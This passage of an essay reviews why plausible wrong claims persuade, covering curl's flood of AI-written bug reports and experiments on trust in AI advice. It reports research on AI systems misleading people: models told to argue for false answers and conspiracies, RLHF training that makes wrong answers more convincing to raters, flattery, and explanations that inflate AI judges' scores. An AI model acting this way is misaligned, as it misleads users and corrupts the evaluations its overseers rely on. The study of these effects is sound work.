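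A record of won arguments is stronger evidence for a claim when the opponents were likely to find any flaw in it. If a claim is false but each opponent has only a 2% chance of raising the objection that refutes it, the claim will survive 50 independent arguments 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Even if true claims always survive, 50 wins are then only 2.7 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. Five wins against opponents who each had an even chance of finding the flaw would be 32 times as likely.

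*focusing on bad criticism is dangerous to your epistemics* gives another first-hand account. Its author worries that spending too much time on bad criticism makes them immune to later criticism that sounds similar, and makes their own position start to feel like the virtuous one.

The essay on debate recommends seeking out thoughtful critics. It also advises against conceding to a practiced arguer just because no answer comes to mind. If the question matters, people can think it over later, since getting past a dialogue tree takes much less time than building one, though still more than most people will give to a stranger's argument.

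### Minutes to write, hours to refute

A programmer needs only an impression of bridges to claim that nobody moves one. Wayne interviewed 17 engineers to answer this claim and others like it. Correcting such an argument takes more work than writing one whose steps merely look plausible, because the critic must find the false step, learn what is true and explain it to people who lack the background.

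A comment with several entangled errors can be harder to correct than a comment with one. A LessWrong moderator described trying to answer comments that had three or more such errors. The moderator would sometimes start a reply four or five times and then give up, because no first sentence could adequately convey the problem. Such comments got a downvote but no explanation.

One argument for confident errors is that they attract corrections. Another LessWrong commenter said it is well known that the best way to get an explanation from the internet is to make a confident false claim instead of asking. The argument has some merit, because a false claim gives knowledgeable people something definite to fix, and their corrections stay on the page for later readers. The truck owners, for example, got their explanation of displacement after several wrong answers.

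Someone who had been supplying the explanations replied that this commenter had used the trick before. They said that answering politely while frustrated drained their energy, and that it made them much less keen on the site. They ended with "Please stop." The person who posts the false claim learns from the correction, but the corrector has to do the work. If correctors leave as a result, later errors are more likely to go uncorrected.

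### False vulnerability reports at curl

The work of correcting wrong claims is usually hard to measure, but the software project curl has published enough detail to estimate it. curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw in it. The maintainers can't skip a report the way a reader can skip a comment, because the flaw might be real.

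In April 2019 the curl project began paying rewards for real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a site for reporting them. A few years later, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg counted 415 reports. Of these, 64 identified real vulnerabilities and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The other 66% did neither, but they had typically been easy to spot and discard.

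Stenberg then described two false reports that people seemed to have written with AI. One claimed that details of an unpublished vulnerability had leaked. The sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the team closed the report quickly. The other arrived on 28 December 2023 and claimed that curl's WebSocket code could write past the end of a memory buffer. It was written in good English, included details and a proposed fix, and came from a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg thought it looked better than the average first report.

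Within 19 minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the problem. He closed the report that afternoon, after several rounds of questions. A reader of the post identified where the report's reasoning failed. The code did use a function that can overflow a buffer, but it first checked that the data would fit. The sender had noticed the function but had not followed the code far enough to see that it was harmless there. Both reports were false, and the more plausible one took more work to refute.

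By July 2025 the problem had grown. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. The team had received eight reports in the previous week, which amounted to 12 to 96 person-hours of work. Some of its seven members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

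At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 hours reading reports for every real vulnerability. If earlier reports had taken as long to assess, the earlier figure would have been 10 to 78 hours. AI wasn't the only cause, since most of the invalid reports weren't in the 20%. Stenberg wrote that "human slop" was also increasing, though the team often suspected that AI had written some of it.

In RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg said that two years earlier, a report with some substance meant somebody had spent time thinking about the problem. Now people could pass on whatever an AI had told them without any effort and give the team a couple of hours of work. So the detail in a report was no longer much evidence of a real flaw.

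HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but new users can open another account. Many senders seemed to believe they were helping. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the rewards would stop on 31 January 2026 to reduce the number of bad reports.

### Better reports and more work

The false reports then all but disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), which Stenberg published in April, says that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of real vulnerabilities had recovered:

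| Reports to curl | How many | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who only wanted money. Better AI tools probably mattered more, because people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Careful users were getting good results from AI even when the slop was at its worst. In September 2025, a researcher using an AI code analyzer sent curl a list of suspected problems that led to about 50 fixes. Stenberg told a conference in February 2026 that such tools could find flaws that others had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

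By 17 November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl that year, as many as the rewards program had uncovered from 2019 to July 2025. A researcher at Anthropic found one of them with the company's scanning service. It could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, and the curl team rated it "high" for severity, the first such rating since 2023.

Anthropic's email about the November scan, from the same service, listed 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found no bug in three. The last finding had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 findings identified real bugs, and the main remaining error was exaggerating how serious they were. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which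 lowered the number it confirmed.

These reports still take a lot of time to read. Stenberg complains that they are always too long, however simple the problem. etn.se's *New problem* reports that people can submit the same flaw several days in a row, and that the maintainer of another project, HAProxy, sees this too. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg in April as saying that the slop had given way to a "plain security report tsunami" that took hours every day. His project's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, and in October they made the less serious ones public so that outsiders could help assess them.

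A true report can take as long to check as a false one, but checking it gives the maintainers a flaw to fix. Many reports now include a program that triggers the flaw, so they can start by running it.

### How common are such cases?

These accounts show that a false argument can win over people who lack one piece of knowledge, and that correcting it can take far more work than making it. They don't show how often either happens, because Luu makes a hobby of questioning people at parties who explain fields outside their own, and people rarely publish essays about explanations that turned out to be right.

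One reader of the essay on debate said that about 80% of their frustrating arguments with dedicated defenders of a position came from misunderstanding, and that none matched the one in the essay. The reader believed that cases like that one happened but wondered how common they were.

The curl project's figures are more informative because it counted all its reports, including the good ones. But they describe people looking for security flaws, often for money, and wouldn't apply to a thread about canoes. Even at curl, the figures soon changed. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities roughly tripled in the nine months after July 2025.

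## Experiments on people reading AI answers and explanations

The curl maintainers can tell whether a report is right by reading the code, but people who ask an AI system a question often can't check the answer, or don't try. To find out how well people judge such answers, researchers show them answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

### Programming answers and medical advice

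In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) tested the complaint behind Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT 517 questions from the site, compared its answers with human programmers' answers, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's. Twelve programmers who were shown both kinds of answer overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's 39% of the time. They preferred the human answers overall, but chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time. When asked why they had preferred some wrong answers, they said those answers were comprehensive and well put.

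The 52% figure is out of date, because Kabir and colleagues tested the free ChatGPT of the time, which ran on GPT-3.5. Current models are far better at programming, and many run code before they answer. Some of the questions were also posted after ChatGPT's release, so its training data may not have covered them. The 39% figure is about readers, so better models don't make it obsolete in the same way, but it is based on only 12 people. Better models also make fewer errors for readers to overlook, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

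In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform. The rest came from an AI model, and physicians had sorted them into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. They were also inclined to follow the inaccurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary care.

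Accuracy did affect these ratings somewhat. But a patient usually sees only one answer, and if an inaccurate answer reads as well as a doctor's, the patient has no sign that they should look further.

Practice at reading AI answers may not help much. Evaluators who graded AI answers over several rounds relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and they accepted well-formed answers that were wrong.

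### Giving up "I don't know"

*Overreliance* means following advice more often than its accuracy warrants. It is hard to measure when an AI is usually right, because following its advice is then sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing questions that the AI would get wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in an Asterix film. Little online text mentions such details, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, made up a wrong answer nearly every time.

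In one experiment, participants could decline to answer any question by writing "I don't know" or something similar, or by leaving it blank. People without AI declined on 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could click for AI advice.

Another experiment also recorded how confident people were. The table shows its results when nothing was at stake. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the two rows above it.

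| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% |
| Right | 28% | 10% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 30 | 76 |

Wrong answers rose by 34 percentage points, while "I don't know" answers fell by 16 points and right answers by 18. The advice therefore led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", and others when they would have been right on their own.

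Paying people for accuracy helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. When paid this way, people with AI asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got 17% right instead of 10%. But they still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time. At those rates, people with AI would lose about 38 cents over six questions, and people without it about 8 cents. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

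In the last experiment, the advice appeared without people asking for it, as AI summaries do above search results. When no money was at stake, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found AI reliable on other subjects has good reason to prefer its answer to a blank. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5 and two other recent models on the same questions. All three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right about the others. Relying on one of those models in the same way might well have raised people's scores.

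These experiments measure how people treat an answer they can't check, and provide almost no evidence of how often AI gives wrong answers. They also don't show whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. The participants had no sign that these six questions were different from the ones that AI handles well.

### Finding out that the adviser was wrong

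One such sign is *ground-truth feedback*, which means being told afterwards whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference this feedback makes.

The participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. The hardest question, which 19% got right, was labeled "canoe" and is presumably related to the puzzle about the stone.

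Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some people learned the correct answer after every question, and others never did.

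In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant was very unsure about, and the adviser was right about it roughly half the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI had to talk them out of a right answer to succeed. The table shows how often it changed their answer.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
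|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The always-wrong adviser persuaded confident people slightly more often (48% against 38%), though that gap could easily be chance. With feedback, people became much warier of the always-wrong adviser. They still gave way 61% of the time when they were unsure, but about 40% might have switched anyway by guessing again.

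Feedback also made the always-right adviser better at misleading people when it finally argued for a wrong answer. It succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 38% without feedback. Participants who got feedback had learned that the adviser was right four times out of four, sometimes when they had been confident and wrong, so they had good reason to trust it. Goldman recommends that novices who can't judge an argument look at track records. This is good advice on average, even though a good record makes an adviser's next error more persuasive.

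Participants' doubts about an adviser did not always stop them from following it. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it changed 61% of their answers. In the second, people with no feedback thought the always-wrong adviser had made more errors than the always-right one, but followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer on an earlier question, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants also could not tell whether an adviser that kept being wrong was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

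The arguments themselves accounted for much of the persuasion. In the third experiment, some participants got only a message that named one answer as correct, with no conversation. These hints changed 17% of answers on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. Among participants whose adviser had always been wrong but who hadn't been told so, hints persuaded 16% and conversations 48%.

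Trust in the AI generally started high and fell only when feedback exposed its errors. In a fourth experiment, some people talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. When adviser and participant disagreed on the first question, participants changed their answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 50% of the time with a human adviser.

The 48% figure does not measure how often AI misleads its users, because Jones and colleagues told the AI to argue for wrong answers, which ordinary assistants are rarely told to do. Most participants were also students with no financial reason to get the answers right, and each had only five short conversations.

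Feedback in real life is also rarely as clear as it was in the experiment. Someone who takes dietary or career advice may wait years for a result that has many other causes. Insecure code from Stack Overflow still runs, so the person who copied it may not notice the flaw.

### Do explanations help or mislead?

An AI's explanation could improve readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) by showing them where its reasoning goes wrong. It could also just lower their threshold for accepting an answer (c), so that they accept more of its answers, right or wrong.

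In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to judge, for example, whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the AI model GPT-4o, and some also got an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each judgment, they learned whether they had been right.

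None of the explanations meaningfully changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect for the mildly persuasive one. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone. Participants who saw them also took longer to decide.

The AI was right roughly 70% of the time, so following it more often should have improved people's scores, but it didn't. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because the explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it. The analysis needs repeating because it wasn't planned in advance, but it suggests that the explanations lowered c (the threshold for agreeing) without raising d′ (the ability to tell right predictions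 from wrong ones).

An explanation in this task can do little to help the reader judge the AI's prediction, because whether a student passes depends on many things that aren't in the profile. The AI can say that the student has never failed a class and studies for five to ten hours a week, but the reader already has those facts, and checking them won't show whether this student is an exception.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, reached a similar conclusion, first with visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. In the first experiment, 27 students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a paragraph of text or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI's answer. They could revise their choice at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw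 the AI's answer, and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

In a second experiment with 100 people, those who saw the AI's written explanation solved only 16% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, compared with 38% for those who saw the probabilities the AI gave to each option. Cohen and colleagues concluded that fluent explanations increased trust but made people much less able to recover from the AI's errors. They called this the persuasion paradox.

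Their revised analysis is more cautious. It found that the differences in error recovery on the puzzles were not statistically significant, and it dropped the general claim. It now concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task. The main reason is a third experiment, which used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The 80 participants, in groups of 20, answered ten questions each:

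| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Both columns went up when people saw the AI's explanations, so the explanations helped these readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If the explanations had only made people more willing to agree, the first column would have gone up and the second down. The AI got 60% of the questions right. People who saw its explanations did better than that, and the other three groups did worse.

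The size of that success depends on the experiment's design. Cohen and colleagues picked the questions so that the AI got six right and four wrong, so its score doesn't measure how good AI is at the LSAT. This selection also left people plenty of errors to correct. If the AI had been right on 95% of the questions, even excellent readers could hardly have beaten it. The experiment had no group without AI, so we don't know how many questions these students would have got right alone, and its groups of 20 were small. Marusich and colleagues cite another LSAT experiment, by Jessica Bo and others, in which AI responses raised people's accuracy by 10% but still left them 4% below the AI alone.

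Explanations helped with the LSAT but not with the other tasks. As a possible reason, Cohen and colleagues point out that an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, whereas someone reading about a visual puzzle has to translate sentences back into shapes. The language model also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so its explanations may have been worse.

The results also fit the earlier experiments on human arguments, where people did best on problems whose steps they could check for themselves. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so when the AI says that an option follows from the passage, the reader can check the passage. Readers can't check a prediction about a student this way. The idea that checkability explains the results is only a guess until somebody varies how checkable the AI's explanations are while keeping the task the same.

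One part of the original paradox, Cohen and colleagues' warning that trust and clarity ratings are poor guides to performance, looks weak even in the original data. Among the kinds of support that participants rated, the highest-rated one also led to the highest accuracy in both tasks (the AI's probabilities for the visual puzzles and its explanations for the LSAT). With only three kinds of support in each task, this could be a coincidence.

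### Does a true claim have an advantage?

A *truth advantage* is the extra success an arguer has when arguing for a true claim rather than a false one. Jones and colleagues could measure it because they assigned the AI to argue for both right and wrong answers. To keep the AI's record from confusing the comparison, they looked only at questions where that record didn't depend on whether the current answer was true. Across all four experiments, the AI changed people's answers 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. That is a likelihood ratio of only 1.14, so being persuaded by this AI was very little evidence that it was right.

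The truth advantage depended heavily on people's initial confidence, measured on a scale from 0% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty). It was only about 1 percentage point for someone at 50% confidence, but about 17 points for someone at 90%. Nearly all of this came from people who already had the right answer, who were harder to talk out of it the more confident they were.

Such confidence doesn't offer general protection, however. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about things they are unsure of, and when participants were unsure, the truth had almost no advantage.

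Some of the advantage may have come from the AI abandoning its assigned position, which it did in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood but in only one of 1,467 where it defended the truth. Some false positions were very hard to defend. For one question, the AI had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size on day 5. The correct answer is day 9, and the AI conceded in 54% of those conversations. When the researchers left out the conversations with concessions, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though its link to confidence didn't weaken. GPT-5, which they used in the fourth experiment, never conceded.

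In that experiment, human advisers seemed to depend more than GPT-5 on their claims being true. On the last question, humans succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Because the advisers' claims were equally likely to be true or false, a participant should have been about 66% confident in a new answer if persuaded by a human, but only 55% if persuaded by GPT-5. GPT-5 was thus close to the skilled arguer who can make almost any claim sound convincing. However, the difference between humans and GPT-5 in how much truth helped them persuade was not statistically significant.

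The human results are also relevant to honest mistakes in comment threads. Advisers who had to argue for a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had initially chosen that answer, and 26% of the time if they had initially rejected it. So people may argue more persuasively for a false answer when they believe it than when they don't, although these groups are small.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

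Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, on a subject where people have more at stake than in a physics quiz. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

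The table shows the average change in belief. Except where it says otherwise, the AI had permission to make things up.

| AI model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
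| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the AI moved people about equally far whether it argued for or against the conspiracy theories. Among the newer models, Gemini did better arguing against the theories and Claude did better arguing for them, so arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, participants said the arguments for conspiracies were stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and taught them more new information.

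This agrees with Jones's results more than it may seem. Participants in Costello's first experiment started at an average of 55 on a scale where 50 means undecided, and Jones found almost no truth advantage among people who were unsure. The studies used different scales and kinds of question, but both suggest that AI can push undecided people towards a falsehood about as easily as towards the truth.

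In the first experiment, large changes of mind were more often toward the truth, which the average doesn't show. 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The researchers noticed this only after looking at the full spread of results, but a similar pattern appeared in the fourth experiment.

The AI could raise belief in conspiracies without many outright lies. When arguing for conspiracies, Claude made false claims 41% of the time and Gemini 89%, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. When instructed to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Checking each statement separately wouldn't show that such an argument is misleading.

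Still, the instruction removed about two thirds of the effect, while arguments against conspiracies worked roughly as well as before. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

After the first experiment, an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, and belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. Everyone who had read the false argument got an immediate, detailed correction, which rarely happens in a comment thread.

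The truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. If that holds outside the laboratory, fewer false beliefs picked up from an AI would reach comment threads than the changes in belief imply. But participants only said what they would share, and did not actually publish anything.

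### Who was harder to persuade

In Jones's experiments, participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of the initial questions right, but the AI persuaded them just as often. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. In Costello's experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more easily, whether it argued for or against a theory. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

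Jones and colleagues also searched the conversations for tactics associated with successful persuasion. When the AI flattered people in its first message, the odds that they would end up agreeing with it were about 2.5 times as high. The AI chose when to flatter, so this doesn't prove that the flattery changed anyone's mind. GPT-5 flattered people far less often than the older GPT-4.5 but was still very persuasive.

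## Experiments on AI systems that write and grade explanations

Developers use people's judgments of AI answers to train AI models. If people approve answers partly for their style, training can make models better at writing in that style, whether or not their answers are correct. AI models now do much of the grading too, and they have a similar weakness.

### How training can reward plausibility

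Training on human ratings usually means *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People rate a model's answers, or pick the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
3. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that it writes more answers of the kind that score well.

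Correctness affects this process only through the raters. When they are in a hurry, or don't know the subject, they approve what looks right.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 60% of its answers overall. If training makes the model right 60% of the time, approval rises to 64%. If training leaves it right half the time but makes its wrong answers plausible enough that raters approve 60% of those, approval rises to 70%. The training algorithm responds only to approval, so it favors the second change. This incentive would disappear only if raters could never mistake a wrong answer for a correct one.

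This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it and the model doesn't intend to deceive. But the example doesn't show which change is easier for a real model to make.

### A test with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training.

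In one task, which tested reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had experience of such work and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the other task, the model wrote short Python programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

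Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other predicted the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This method resembled how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after |
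|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but the raters approved more of the answers and made more mistakes. After the training based on judgments of arguments, 58.5% of their verdicts were wrong, which is worse than chance.

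People judging the reading task used their full three minutes before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters hadn't become careless. According to the raters' comments, the arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their evidence, some of it invented, looked more relevant.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers only, and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this training did not improve the explanations, and raters who found them unconvincing often chose "not sure". A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models that had learned almost nothing about the task.

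### What a re-run changed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report problems with the code behind the reading result. During training, the code cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length, partly because the model, Llama 2, couldn't take in long texts. GPT-4o compared the versions for them and judged that 86–88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code also didn't give the reward models any of the story.

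The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so training could only improve how the argument sounded. In the re-run, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question, and argued for it.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the chatbot users' preferences, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. In the original setup its accuracy had fallen as its reward rose, but this no longer happened. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn the task, but some other change also mattered.

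Wen's team said they limited the information by design, because real raters don't have time to read long documents. Chandna and colleagues answer that Wen's paper never mentions this. They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't ask people to judge the results. They didn't try to fix a milder fault in the programming task, where the code cut off the text of about a third of the problems.

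The raters' mistakes are still informative, because the raters approved most of the wrong answers despite having the complete story. But the reading experiment can't show that ordinary training on human ratings has this effect, because neither the model nor its reward had access to the truth. When both faults were fixed, the model could apparently earn reward more easily by being right. It is still unclear what happens when problems are too hard for the model to solve and for the raters to check.

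Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Users may reward agreement as well as polish. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model on those preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

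### AI judges and plausible explanations

An *AI judge* is a model that grades AI models' answers. Developers use AI judges to test models and to supply rewards in training. In October 2026, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* introduced the JUPE benchmark, which tests whether explanations affect how AI judges grade answers about images.

Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, but no answer key. It rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make AI models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly.

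The researchers kept these answers fixed and changed only the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plain explanation of 80 to 100 words for each existing answer. It also produced step-by-step reasoning together with the answer, then rewrote that reasoning using each of 41 persuasion techniques.

One control was a vacuous explanation, which mentioned careful examination and "key visual elements" without naming any. The other was a mismatched explanation taken from a different question, so a judge might read about the disease burden in Tajikistan under an answer about national incomes.

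The table shows averages over 14 judges. A lower c means a judge accepts answers more readily, and d′ measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
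| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The three kinds of supporting explanation made judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. None of the changes in d′, a measure of how well judges told right answers from wrong ones, was clearly different from zero. The researchers call this pattern *plausibility capture*.

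Most of the damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy. With plain explanations, the average judge caught about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers but accepted 9 more of the 84 correct ones, so accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, from 58.3%. If 90% of the answers had been correct, the same shift would have raised accuracy from 73% to 82%, making the explanations look helpful.

The shift also makes the model under test look more accurate. GPT-5.4 mini was right on 47% of these questions, but the judges accepted 67% of its answers without explanations and 78% with plain explanations. If a developer used those verdicts as a training reward, the model could gain 11 or 12 points by attaching an explanation to each answer, without getting any more answers right.

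Judges who had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" accepted it 36–39% of the time when it came with a supporting explanation, and called it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. With vacuous text instead, these figures were 10% and 7%, so only a small part of the effect comes from judges being inconsistent or reacting to the presence of text.

On average, deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain explanation. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric was unrelated to how many wrong answers were accepted. However, GPT-5.4 mini was told to keep the original evidence and not to invent visual details when it rewrote the reasoning, so the result shows that extra rhetoric doesn't help an explanation that already supports the answer. A persuader free to make up evidence might do better.

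### What the judges were responding to

The controls show that adding a paragraph of text is not enough to make judges accept an answer. Vacuous text made them slightly stricter. Mismatched explanations made them reject more than half of the correct answers, although their instructions were to decide whether the answer was correct according to the image. They seem to have been partly grading how well the explanation supported the answer.

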